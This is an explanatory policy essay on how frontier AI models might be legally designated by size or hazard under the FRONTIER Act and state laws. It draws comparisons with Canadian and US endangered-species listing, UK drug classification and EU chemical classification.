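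The bill's revenue and spending tests would tie a developer's duties to its size. Capability would matter only indirectly, through the amount of compute used to train the model. The sponsors' summary, reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), also says that requirements vary with the size of the developer. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, instead writes that the duties would depend on what a system can do.

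Suppose two companies each train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and both models can break into well-defended computer systems. The first company has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on development over three years, so it is very large and must submit to the six-monthly assessment. The second is a research company that has spent $12 billion but earned nothing. It fails the revenue test for the top tier and also the test for the middle tier. It would have to publish a report on its model and report serious incidents, but no outside body would examine its safety practices.

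King identifies this gap and proposes that either revenue or spending should be enough to place a company in the top tier. That would bring in the research company, but not a third company that built an equally dangerous model using 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, because the bill would not cover that model at all. King also wants the Under Secretary to be able to lower the compute threshold, since the bill would only allow raising it.

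Under the size tests, a company's accounts show which tier it belongs to, so its duties can begin before scientists agree about a model. Companies that can spend $10 billion on development can also afford an intensive assessment. For now, size is probably also a reasonable guide to hazard, because training the most capable models is expensive. It becomes a worse guide when a smaller company matches those models at lower cost, or when a large company releases a model with few dangerous abilities.

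The outside assessment can't correct such errors because it comes after the developer has been placed in its tier. If assessors found that a very large developer's models posed little danger, the developer would still owe another assessment six months later. Smaller companies would have no licensed assessor to identify models that might belong in a higher tier. The assessment is also mainly about risk rather than hazard, since assessors judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. They would have to consider what the models can do, but the bill does not use their view of the hazard to set the tier.

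Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a less developed proposal, would put testing earlier. It would require AI companies to hold federal charters, renewable every ten years, and companies valued at $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. High-risk systems would go through tests in isolated government facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The plan therefore also uses company size as a trigger, but the testing requirement would depend on a system's risk.

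### The bill in December 2026

Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026. In September, Saxena reported that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Democrats, Trahan's party, won majorities in both chambers in the 3 November elections, which gave them control of the next Congress and made a quick compromise less attractive to them.

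On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised version that would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, Broadband Breakfast reports. This would fill much of the gap between a critical assessment and an emergency suspension. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Politico also reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

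Much of the disagreement is about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The July version would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would not override stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This would remove one of the bill's main attractions for companies, a single set of rules for the whole country. Trahan had published a summary of the revision by the end of November, but not its full text.

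If the present Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before it ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and Trahan or Obernolte would have to introduce it again. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on 2 December that states were still legislating in the absence of a comprehensive federal law.

### State laws and South Korea

California's SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as the FRONTIER Act. Every developer of a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP has some transparency and incident-reporting duties, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely. Broadband Breakfast reports that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, and that Illinois was the first state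 to require annual independent audits of frontier developers.

| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and over $500 million in annual revenue for the upper tier | The developer applies the legal definition | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk and report incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Compute and revenue, as in California | The developer applies the legal definition; a new state office oversees compliance | Publish safety information and report incidents | 1 January 2027 |
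| Illinois, SB 315 | Being a frontier developer as the act defines it | The developer applies the legal definition | Have an independent auditor check compliance with the act's safeguards every year | Audits begin in 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, plus further criteria from the science ministry | The developer applies the ministry's criteria | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and manage safety incidents | 22 January 2026 |

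Under all four laws, developers work out for themselves whether they are covered. This would be more of a problem if coverage depended on a finding about hazard, because developers have much more room for honest disagreement about whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice than about whether they earned $500 million.

Illinois comes closest to requiring an outside assessment, but its audits check whether a developer complies with its safeguards. As with the middle tier of the FRONTIER Act, the audit applies to developers that already owe extra duties and does not decide who owes them.

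Each year, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that set the state's tiers and recommend changes, taking into account technical developments and international standards. Only the legislature can adopt those changes, so an expert finding that the compute threshold was outdated would not by itself bring any developer under the law.

South Korea's act also has a separate category of "high-impact" AI, for systems used in sensitive areas such as health care, energy and hiring. A company must judge whether its system qualifies. If it is unsure, it can ask the science ministry to confirm the classification, and the ministry can consult an expert committee. An outside assessment can therefore come before the duties apply, but only if the company asks for it. The category depends largely on how people use a system, so it would not cover a general model with dangerous abilities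 that nobody had yet put to a sensitive use.

### International assessments without legal effect

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an institution. The Assembly asked them for an annual report that summarises the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without prescribing policy. Their remit excludes military uses. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

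The International AI Safety Report has a similar purpose, but governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio chairs the work, and more than 100 experts contribute. The report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can manage them. It makes no policy recommendations.

Both bodies separate science from legal decisions more completely than any of the national schemes do. Their reports don't change any developer's legal duties, so governments and companies have less reason to press for a particular finding. A government can also ignore an alarming finding without having to explain itself. Because both bodies summarise research about AI in general, a regulator deciding whether a particular model belongs in a higher tier would still have to test that model or find someone who had.

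Even the report's terms don't always mean the same thing in law. The Center for American Progress notes that the 2026 edition divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks". The last group covers harms from widespread use across society, such as mass job losses. Under the EU's AI Act, a cyberattack by a single criminal can be a systemic risk if the harm could spread widely enough, whereas the report would class it as misuse. A regulator could use the report's evidence about cyberattacks but would have to decide separately whether a model met the Act's definition.

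## What does the listing of endangered species show about separating science from the legal decision?

Governments can ignore the international AI reports, but Canada's endangered-species law requires the government to respond to a scientific finding. A committee of experts assesses how close a species is to disappearing. The federal cabinet then decides whether to add the species to a legal list. Listing a species triggers the legal duties. The cabinet may refuse, but it must publish its reasons. If it doesn't act within nine months of receiving the finding, the environment minister must list the species as the experts advised. Even so, Canadian governments have refused or delayed protection for many species that people fish or hunt, and they have found a way to postpone the start of the nine months.

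### How the experts assess a species

The Committee on the Status of Endangered Wildlife in Canada (COSEWIC) has assessed species since 1977 and became the official assessor under Canada's *Species at Risk Act* (2002). The environment minister appoints its members, for renewable terms of up to four years, after consulting other ministers and outside experts. Members need expertise in a field such as genetics or population dynamics, or in community or Aboriginal traditional knowledge, and they must exercise their own judgement. The minister also supplies the staff, much as the European Commission does for its AI panel. But COSEWIC decides which species to assess first and can set its own meeting rules.

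Anyone may apply for an assessment. COSEWIC works from a status report, which a subcommittee of specialists must approve. The committee must reach a finding within a year of receiving the report. It can place the species at one of several levels of danger, find that it is not at risk, or conclude that there is too little information to decide. It must give reasons, and the finding goes into a public registry whether or not the government agrees with it.

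COSEWIC leaves political, social and economic factors to the government. The Government of Canada's *Species at Risk Act annual report for 2011* justifies this division by saying that scientists should assess species independently, while elected officials, who are accountable to the public, should make the decisions that affect Canadians. COSEWIC's assessment still covers more than a species' biology, because it must also identify threats such as logging or fishing. Two populations of the same size could therefore get different ratings if a company was about to cut down the forest where one lived. In the terms used for AI models, the rating is closer to risk than to hazard.

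COSEWIC is independent, but it lacks the capacity to review every species at risk at least once every ten years, as the Act requires. *The Canadian Species at Risk Act at 20* (2025), a review by a co-chair of one of COSEWIC's specialist subcommittees, reports that the committee completes about 50 to 60 assessments a year, including reassessments, on an annual budget of between C$1.2 million and C$1.9 million. According to figures from Canada's auditor general cited in the review, clearing the backlog would take 106 reassessments a year until 2030, not counting assessments of new species.

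### From the finding to the duties

The minister has 90 days to publish a response to each finding. Officials then consult provinces, Indigenous peoples, landowners, industries and the public about what listing would cost and achieve. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Consultation on Amending the List of Species* (2026) tells participants that they can't use the consultation to reopen COSEWIC's assessment, although they can submit scientific information that the committee didn't consider.

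After that, the minister makes a recommendation to the Governor in Council, which in practice means the cabinet. The cabinet can accept the assessment and list the species, decide not to list it, or refer the assessment back to COSEWIC for more work. It must give public reasons if it decides not to list the species or refers the assessment back. One order, the Government of Canada's *Species at Risk Act: order amending Schedule 1* (2007), proposed listing 36 species, not listing two fish (the Bering cisco and the black redhorse), and referring the assessment of the ghost antler lichen back to COSEWIC.

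The duties depend on the level of danger.

| Status | Meaning | What becomes an offence | What the government must prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endangered | Likely to disappear soon from the wild in Canada or become extinct | Killing, harming, capturing or trading individuals, or damaging their dens, nests or other residences | A proposed recovery strategy within one year, followed by an action plan |
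| Threatened | Likely to become endangered unless something changes | The same acts | A proposed recovery strategy within two years, followed by an action plan |
| Special concern | May become threatened or endangered | Nothing new | A management plan within three years |

These prohibitions take effect immediately only for migratory birds, aquatic species and species on federal land. Elsewhere, the provinces mostly decide on protection, although the cabinet can extend the federal prohibitions to provincial land if the minister believes provincial law is ineffective. *Fixing the Canadian Species at Risk Act* (2021) reports that the government had never used that power, and that federal land makes up only about 4% of the country outside the northern territories. Two species with the same rating can therefore receive very different protection, depending on where they live.

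Economic interests can affect how strictly the government protects a species even after the cabinet has listed it, because the minister can permit activities that incidentally harm the species. To get a permit, an applicant must have considered the reasonable alternatives and chosen the best one, must take all feasible steps to limit the harm, and must not jeopardise the species' survival or recovery.

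### The default listing rule and its clock

Under the *default listing rule* in section 27 of the Act, the expert finding takes legal effect if the government doesn't decide in time. The cabinet has nine months after receiving the assessment to list the species, decline to list it or refer the matter back to COSEWIC. If it does none of these, the minister "shall" amend the list to match COSEWIC's finding. Without this rule, a government could avoid listing a commercially valuable fish by doing nothing. The rule is meant to make it refuse openly and explain why.

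The words "after receiving" weaken the nine-month deadline. COSEWIC sends its assessment to the minister, and the Act sets no deadline for the minister to pass it on to the cabinet. Officials told members of Parliament, in a hearing on openparliament.ca, that under government policy the nine months start only when the cabinet receives the assessment. Another speaker, also on openparliament.ca, said the cabinet had still not received the assessments of many marine species COSEWIC had assessed in 2006 and 2007, such as the American eel and a cod-like fish called the cusk.

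The current timetable follows the same reading. Environment and Climate Change Canada says the minister generally forwards an assessment within twelve months of publishing the response, once consultations are complete. With the 90 days for the response and the cabinet's nine months, the total is about 24 months, the government's current target. But the target is a policy, so missing it does not cause a species to be listed. The minister can also extend the consultations, and only has to publish the reasons and the next steps.

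According to *The Canadian Species at Risk Act at 20*, which draws on research from 2019, most decisions took much longer than nine months, and the government had not listed any species by default. That zero could in principle be a sign of success, since a good deadline would make the cabinet decide before the default applied. The long waits before the cabinet received assessments make that explanation unlikely. COSEWIC assessed the redside dace, a small freshwater fish, as endangered in 2007, and the government listed it in April 2017. Two of its populations disappeared in the meantime. (The recovery strategy then came out in 2024, six years after its legal deadline.)

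The government's position has some merit, because the Act refers to the cabinet's receipt of the assessment and the minister has constitutional duties to consult Indigenous peoples whose rights a listing might affect. The same review criticizes the delays but accepts that nine months is too short to prepare the necessary information with current funding. However, a need for more time doesn't explain why the first stage should have no limit. One proposal on openparliament.ca would have made the minister forward most assessments within three months, while allowing consultation with the boards that manage wildlife under Indigenous land claims agreements.

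*Fixing the Canadian Species at Risk Act* goes further and proposes automatic listing, like the system Ontario had in 2021. Officials would then consider costs when choosing how to protect the species through plans and permits. As a fallback, the paper suggests banning any additional harmful activity while a listing decision is pending. An industry that wanted to expand would then have to wait for the decision, so it would have less incentive to prolong consultations. The paper also notes that the cabinet can extend the nine months it has to decide by referring an assessment back to COSEWIC.

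A default rule for AI would need a start date that the government could not postpone, such as the day the expert body published its finding. It would also need a limit on how often the government could send a finding back. Otherwise, officials who didn't want to place a developer in a higher tier could delay a decision without having to defend a refusal.

### Which species the government refused

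COSEWIC publishes its findings before the government acts on them, so researchers can compare the two. *Biases in legal listing under Canadian endangered species legislation* (Mooers, Prugh and colleagues, 2007) covers 186 species (including subspecies and separate populations) that COSEWIC recommended for listing between 2003 and August 2006. The government listed 156 of them, refused 21 and referred nine back.

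| Group | Recommended | Listed | Share listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibians and reptiles | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| Birds | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Plants | 71 | 69 | 97% |
| Invertebrates | 19 | 17 | 89% |
| Freshwater fish | 17 | 13 | 76% |
| Marine mammals | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Land mammals | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Marine fish | 11 | 1 | 9% |

The difference between harvested and unharvested species is even clearer. Among fish and mammals, the government listed only 5 of 29 harvested species but 27 of 29 others. The one marine fish on the list was the green sturgeon, which has a "disagreeable taste" and no commercial fishery. Location also mattered. The government listed 5 of 18 northern species, compared with 151 of 168 elsewhere, and none of the ten in Nunavut, the large Arctic territory. For northern mammals, its stated reason was that it needed to consult wildlife boards further, even though COSEWIC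 consults those boards before each assessment.

Despite these figures, the government may have followed the law, because the Act allows the cabinet to consider costs, and protecting a fish that people sell usually costs more than protecting a moss. Cost makes it harder to explain the decision not to list the porbeagle, a shark whose numbers had fallen by almost 90%. The fisheries department estimated that listing it would cost the industry between C$865,000 and C$1.82 million over 20 years and eliminate at most eight jobs. Mooers and colleagues argue that the benefits would exceed this cost if Canadians valued the shark's survival at just a few cents each. They conclude that the government had an unstated policy against listing any marine fish with commercial value, however small.

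They also found flaws in how the government compared costs with benefits. Officials usually did the analysis in the nine months before the decision, before anyone had written a recovery plan, so they could not know what recovery would involve. They routinely estimated income from fishing but not the benefits of recovery, and no outside expert had to review the result. Leaving the economic judgement to politicians doesn't ensure that they make it well. A government could make the same mistake if it overrode an expert finding on an AI model because of the cost of acting on it, but counted only the developer's lost revenue and not the harm that acting would prevent.

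Findlay and colleagues extended this work in 2009 with 16 more species and a wider set of possible explanations. Species were less likely to be listed if people harvested them, if they lived in the north or if the fisheries department was responsible for them. The resulting statistical model misclassified fewer than one in ten of 50 later decisions not used to build it, but guessing "listed" every time might also have done fairly well, since the government had listed 84% of the species in the earlier sample. *Fixing the Canadian Species at Risk Act* attributes part of the pattern to different practices in the fisheries and environment departments. In the period that Findlay's group studied, only the fisheries department analysed economic effects during the listing process.

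Creighton and Bennett (2019), in *Taxonomic Biases Persist from Listing to Management for Canadian Species at Risk*, found that fishes and arthropods, which include insects, were still less likely to get legal protection. Unlisted fish were threatened by fishing, hunting or other resource use twice as often as other unlisted species. The study found no evidence that these biases had shrunk. Across all groups, 28.4% of the species that COSEWIC had recommended were not on the legal list. Auditor general figures from 2022, reproduced in *The Canadian Species at Risk Act at 20*, show that the government had not listed 85 of 104 marine species or 34 of 126 freshwater species that COSEWIC had assessed as at risk since 2004. These figures probably include species still awaiting a decision as well as those refused listing.

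Separating the assessment from the decision made it possible to measure how much economic interests influenced which species got protection. It did not prevent that influence, and was not meant to. If one department had both assessed the porbeagle and decided whether to list it, officials could have refused because of the cost and claimed that the shark's population was uncertain. Because COSEWIC had already published its rating, the government had to justify its refusal to list the shark on other grounds.

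### The American approach

The United States tried to keep costs out of the decision altogether. Legal Planet's *On pretextual listings of species for protection under the Endangered Species Act* (2012) explains that, under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, the degree of threat to a species is the only factor in deciding whether to list it. The Fish and Wildlife Service, a federal agency, assesses and lists most species, so ministers have no separate point at which they can accept the science but refuse the listing.

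Anyone may petition the Service to list a species. *How many species in the United States warrant consideration* (Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that follow. The Service should first decide, within 90 days, whether a reasonable person would think from the petition that listing might be justified. If so, it reviews the species against five factors: loss of habitat, overuse by people, disease or predation, inadequate existing regulation, and anything else, natural or man-made, that threatens its survival. If the Service concludes the species needs protection, it proposes a listing and asks for public comment. The whole process should take no more than two years.

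Listing a species usually takes much longer. Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald (2016), in *Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing*, studied 1,338 species that the government listed between 1973 and 2014 and found a median wait of 12.1 years. Plants and invertebrates waited longer than vertebrates. For example, the island night lizard waited little more than a year, while the prairie fringed orchid waited almost fifteen.

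Later findings are more mixed. *Too few, too late* (Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson, 2022) measured the time from petition to protection and found a median of 5.9 years for petitions from 1992 to 1999, 9.1 years for those from 2000 to 2009, and 3.0 years for those from 2010 to 2020. The last figure probably understates the wait, because the study counted only species that had already been listed. A species petitioned for in 2015 and still waiting in 2020 would not have raised the median. The last figure is also based on only 26 species, compared with 203 for the middle period.

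One large petition shows how much such a count can miss. In 2010 the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, petitioned to have 404 freshwater and wetland species in the south-eastern United States listed. Greenwald and colleagues report that 159 of them were still waiting for a decision fifteen years later. The researchers work for the Center, which has an interest in showing that the Service is slow, but outsiders can check the dates of the petition and the decisions.

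The Act itself lets the Service delay a listing by finding that it is "warranted but precluded", meaning that the species deserves protection but more urgent listings come first. The species then joins a list of candidates without getting the Act's full protection. This lets the Service admit that it lacks the resources to act without claiming that the species is safe. The candidate list now contains only 16 species, all from outside the United States, but it is a poor measure of the backlog because the 159 species from the 2010 petition had not reached a final decision.

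Money explains part of the delay. Puckett and colleagues found that the Service listed more species in years when it had a larger listing budget. Even after they allowed for the budget, the rate of listing varied between policy periods, which roughly matched presidential administrations. The statute barred the Service from considering costs when it decided whether to list a species, but an administration could still influence how many decisions the Service made.

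Petitioners can sue when the Service misses a deadline, and many have. Most of the deadline suits from 2005 to 2015 ended in a settlement, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, because nobody disputed that the agency was late. The settlements set a schedule for a decision but didn't dictate its outcome. Puckett and colleagues found that species that became the subject of a suit over a proposed listing had already waited 4.19 years longer than species with no suit. The researchers think that campaigners chose the species with the longest delays, so the finding doesn't mean that lawsuits slow listing down.

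Species listed through citizens' efforts faced threats at least as great, on average, as those the agencies chose themselves, according to a comparison described by Legal Planet. Outside pressure therefore did not fill the list with species that didn't need protection. An AI scheme could similarly let outside researchers request an assessment and require an answer by a fixed date, although the researchers would first need some evidence about the model.

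Conflict over costs thus arises at different stages in Canada and the United States. Canada's cabinet can refuse to protect a species because protection would be too expensive, but it has to give that reason if it makes a decision at all. The American agency can't refuse for that reason, but it can take ten years to decide. Both countries still have delays, and both rely on an assessor without enough money for its workload. In Canada, the public can at least see an independent finding before the government decides. The American deadline is firmer, because the two years start with the petition and a court can enforce them.

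### Criteria for sorting species

Both countries need a way to judge how endangered a species is. The most widely used criteria come from the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). The list has three categories for species at high risk of extinction in the wild: Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered. Assessors check each species against five criteria: a fall in population, a small range, a small and shrinking population, a very small population, and a calculated probability of extinction.

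Each criterion has a numerical threshold for each category. A population that has fallen by at least 30% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, is normally Vulnerable. A fall of 50% makes it Endangered, and a fall of 80% makes it Critically Endangered. A species can also qualify on population size alone, with fewer than 1,000 mature individuals for Vulnerable, 250 for Endangered and 50 for Critically Endangered.

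A species is placed in the highest category it qualifies for under any one criterion. If a frog's population has fallen by 35% and only 200 adults are left, the decline alone would make it Vulnerable, but the low population makes it Endangered. Assessors don't average the two results. Under the same rule, an AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be placed in the top tier, even if it was weak at hacking. Executive Order 14409 has no such rule because it tests only for hacking.

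COSEWIC (2021) uses a version of the IUCN criteria, but the numbers alone do not determine every rating. Under its *Policy for modifying status assessment based on quantitative criteria*, the committee also considers how a species lives and reproduces. All else being equal, an animal that takes many years to mature is in greater danger than one that breeds young. Deciding how much that should change the rating takes judgement, much as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to use judgement as well as test scores.

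Greenwald and colleagues doubt that the United States could rely on numbers alone. Other researchers have proposed quantitative rules for American listings, but these proposals found little support. Listing under the Act involves assessing threats from human activity, which can change suddenly, and population figures are often missing. The Center's researchers acknowledge that their own method of choosing species also involves some subjective judgement.

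The 2010 petition allows a rough comparison between two assessors of the same species. The Center chose its 404 species from the records of NatureServe, an independent scientific organisation. The Fish and Wildlife Service agreed that 374 of them might need protection and rejected only ten, because the evidence was either lacking or against protection. It already considered another 18 to be candidates, and two were extinct. The close agreement offers limited reassurance, because at this first stage the Service decides only whether a species deserves a full review.

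The results varied more after closer study. By 2025 the Service had listed 51 of the species and refused 71, and the Center had withdrawn 139 because researchers had found more populations, revised the classification of a species or concluded that the threats had lessened. (Some species must be counted more than once, because these figures and the number still waiting add up to more than 404.) A quick screen can be useful for choosing what to investigate but still be a poor basis for legal duties. For AI, this suggests that a low standard of evidence, such as the EU panel's "reason to suspect", would be reasonable for starting an assessment but too weak for a designation that cost the developer a great deal.

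### When there is too little evidence

The Red List classes species that assessors know too little about to evaluate as Data Deficient, which doesn't mean they are safe. According to *Fixing the Canadian Species at Risk Act*, about one in six species that the IUCN assesses falls into this category. COSEWIC had placed 62 species in its own version of the category by 2021, and just over half of them were fish.

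Having a category for "we don't know" that is separate from "not at risk" is more honest than forcing assessors to choose a level, but under Canadian law a species in that category gets no protection, and nobody has to gather more evidence about it. COSEWIC moved the Bering wolffish, a northern sea fish, to this category in 2002, and the fish lost its place on a lower legal schedule. Two years later the government said that it would take no further action but encouraged others to provide information. The review found no sign that anyone had provided any.

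Until 1996, the US Fish and Wildlife Service kept lists of this kind, naming nearly 3,500 species that possibly deserved protection but on which it had too little data, according to Greenwald and colleagues. They argue that after the Service dropped the lists, it could no longer show Congress how much work remained or warn companies which species the law might protect next.

An AI scheme could give an inconclusive finding more legal effect. When testers can't tell whether a model crosses a threshold, the law could require the developer to allow further tests or pay for them before a deadline. That would be fairer than making the same demand of a landowner whose property has a rare species, because the developer created the model, profits from it and can run the tests. It would also reduce any benefit a developer gets from keeping the evidence unclear.

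### Where the comparison with AI fails

A developer can influence how its model performs on a hazard test. Fish can be hard to count, but the legal consequences of the count don't make them harder to count. A developer can train a model on questions like those in a known test, train it to refuse them, or choose weak prompts and tools for the evaluation. The scoring is also open to argument, as with GPT-6 Astra's refusals on OpenAI's biology test. A biologist has to worry about missing animals, while an AI assessor also has to ask whether the test drew out the model's full capabilities. Publishing exact criteria makes species listing more predictable, but it could make AI assessments easier to manipulate.

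Wild species also have no owner who controls all the evidence. A landowner can keep scientists out of one forest, but a species often lives in several places, and museums, universities and amateur naturalists may have records of it. In their 2026 study, Greenwald and colleagues reviewed 4,518 species from a database and identified 2,204 that might deserve protection, without asking anyone for permission. An AI developer, however, can keep a new model to itself before release. An AI equivalent of COSEWIC would therefore need its own legal right to test models. COSEWIC has managed without a comparable right, and the EU's scientific panel does not have one.

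An AI designation also differs in restricting the developer, which usually knows the most about the model. Listing a fish restricts the people who might harm it, and they are rarely the main source of evidence about its numbers. A fishing company may lobby the cabinet after COSEWIC has published its finding, but an AI developer could influence the finding itself by deciding what to disclose.

Species also usually change more slowly than AI models. *Trends in Extinction Risk for Imperiled Species in Canada* examined 369 species that COSEWIC had assessed more than once. The status of 115 had worsened, 52 had improved, and more than half had not changed. At that pace, a review every ten years is a reasonable minimum, although it would have been too slow for the redside dace populations that disappeared during a ten-year wait. AI developers can replace a model within months. OpenAI went from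 GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6 Cyber in less than five months. On Canada's timetable, officials would still have been consulting the public about the first model when the third came out.

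## What legal force can an expert finding have?

Canada's species committee and the US Fish and Wildlife Service study similar evidence, but only the US agency can turn its own finding into a legal listing. Some other laws give experts less power than either body has, while others let a finding change people's legal duties even if no official agrees with it.

### From advice to designation

The table orders six arrangements from the weakest legal force to the strongest.

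| Force of the finding | Example | Who makes the legal decision | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The International AI Safety Report | Each government | Any government can ignore the report |
| Duty to consult or respond | The UK's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | Ministers can reject the council's advice once they have asked for it |
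| Effect by default | Canada's species committee | The cabinet | The cabinet can refuse, but the finding takes effect if it misses its deadline |
| Binding on scientific points | The US health department's evaluations of drugs | The Drug Enforcement Administration | The drug agency can reject the overall recommendation but can't redo the science from scratch |
| Automatic effect | Cancer findings under California's Proposition 65 | A state office, which has no choice | No state official can refuse, but courts can check whether the finding qualifies |
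| Designation by the assessor | The US Fish and Wildlife Service | The Service | Courts can annul a listing, and Congress can change the law |

A finding gets its force from the law that uses it, so the same finding can be advisory in one place and binding in another. When the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), concludes that a chemical probably causes cancer, most governments can decide how to respond, but California must add the chemical to a legal list. Some arrangements are partly advisory and partly binding. The EU's AI panel can only advise the Commission to designate a model, but when the panel issues a qualified alert, the AI Office must decide whether to investigate.

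Letting the assessor designate gives a minister no chance to refuse, but a legislature can still overrule the assessor. In 2011, Congress used a budget law to make the Fish and Wildlife Service take most of the wolves in the northern Rocky Mountains off the endangered list. The main drawback is that outsiders can no longer compare what the scientists found with what the government did, as researchers did for Canada's marine fish. Executive Order 14409 may work this way for AI if the NSA Director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Unlike the Service's listings, though, the Director's decisions would not be open to challenge under the order.

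### Advice that governments can reject

The UK's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts illegal drugs into Classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. Ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a body of outside experts, before they ask Parliament to change a drug's class, but they don't have to follow its advice. In 2008 the council advised keeping cannabis in Class C, and in January 2009 the government moved it to Class B. The next month the council advised moving ecstasy from Class A to Class B, and the government refused.

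David Nutt, the psychiatrist who chaired the council, kept disagreeing in public. In a lecture published in October 2009, he argued that ecstasy, LSD and cannabis were less harmful than alcohol or tobacco. Alan Johnson, the Home Secretary, dismissed him at the end of that month, saying that a government adviser could not also campaign against government policy. Several other members of the council resigned.

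Nobody disputed that ministers could reject the council's advice, but there was disagreement over whether its chair could keep telling the public that they had been wrong to do so. Advice without legal force depends heavily on publicity, so limiting what advisers can say in public removes much of their influence. In 2010 the government published principles that protected advisers' freedom to speak, but ministers kept the power to disagree. In 2023 the council advised against making nitrous oxide (laughing gas) a controlled drug, and the government put it in Class C anyway.

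International drug control gives scientists somewhat more authority. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence reviews the evidence on a substance, and WHO then recommends how strictly the drug treaties should control it. The 53 states on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote on the recommendation. Under the 1971 treaty on psychotropic substances, WHO's assessment is "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but states may also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors, so a state can accept WHO's scientific findings and still vote against its recommendation. A change under that treaty needs a two-thirds majority, while the 1961 treaty, which covers cannabis and heroin, requires only a simple majority.

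In 2019, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs remove cannabis from Schedule IV of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which is for drugs that are especially harmful and have little medical value. The commission agreed in December 2020 by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention, but adopted none of WHO's other recommendations on cannabis that year. Any state party to the treaty can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review such a decision, so another group of governments makes the final decision, rather than a court or a second scientific body.

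### EU chemical classification

The EU classifies hazardous chemicals so that every supplier must label them the same way. A national authority or a company can propose a classification. According to REACH Online's *Article 37*, the Committee for Risk Assessment, a group of experts at the European Chemicals Agency, must give its opinion within 18 months. Interested parties get a chance to comment before it does. The European Commission then decides whether to adopt the classification in law.

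The committee's opinion doesn't bind the Commission. The 2024 revision of the law, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires the Commission to act "without undue delay" where it finds a classification appropriate, and "preferably" by the end of the calendar year following the opinion. That date is only a target, and nothing happens by default if the Commission misses it. The revision also lets the Commission ask the European Chemicals Agency or the European Food Safety Authority to prepare a proposal, so the Commission can start the scientific process as well as make the final decision.

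An opinion can have some force outside the EU. According to *Establishing mandatory classification of substances*, since Brexit Britain has had to respond by law within six months of the EU committee publishing an opinion, though it can reach a different conclusion.

Once the Commission adopts a classification, companies can challenge it in court, and the dispute over titanium dioxide shows what judges look for. In 2016, France's health and safety agency proposed classifying titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, toys and medicines, as presumed to cause cancer when inhaled. The Committee for Risk Assessment supported a weaker classification, "suspected" of causing cancer. The Commission adopted the weaker classification in 2019 for powders containing at least 1% of particles no wider than 10 micrometres.

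Manufacturers and users sued, and the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the classification in 2022. France and the Commission appealed and lost (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium*, 2025).

The case depended on a study in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling titanium dioxide. Lungs can normally clear out particles, but clearance fails if too many build up. The resulting inflammation can cause tumours even when the particles aren't especially toxic, so tumours in overloaded lungs would be poor evidence that titanium dioxide itself causes cancer. The committee therefore had to work out how full the rats' lungs had been. It calculated the volume of the particles by dividing their mass by the standard density of individual particles. But very small particles of titanium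 dioxide form clumps with gaps in them. If a clump had half the density of a solid particle, the same mass would take up twice as much space, and lungs that seemed safely below the limit might have been over it.

The General Court decided that the committee had used the wrong density. The Court of Justice ruled that the General Court should have left that scientific question to the experts. It still upheld the annulment, on the narrower ground that nothing in the committee's opinion showed it had considered clumping when it chose the density. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025) explains that authorities must be able to show a court that they took every relevant factor into account, even when the science is uncertain.

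Tamara Ćapeta, the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice on the case, had recommended overturning the annulment. In her view, the committee knew about clumping and had merely explained its choice badly. Her disagreement with the Court shows a weakness in its approach, because judges can't call clumping a "relevant factor" without forming some view of the science. The test is still usable, because judges can read an opinion and see whether the experts dealt with an obvious objection, even if they couldn't calculate the density of particles in a rat's lung themselves.

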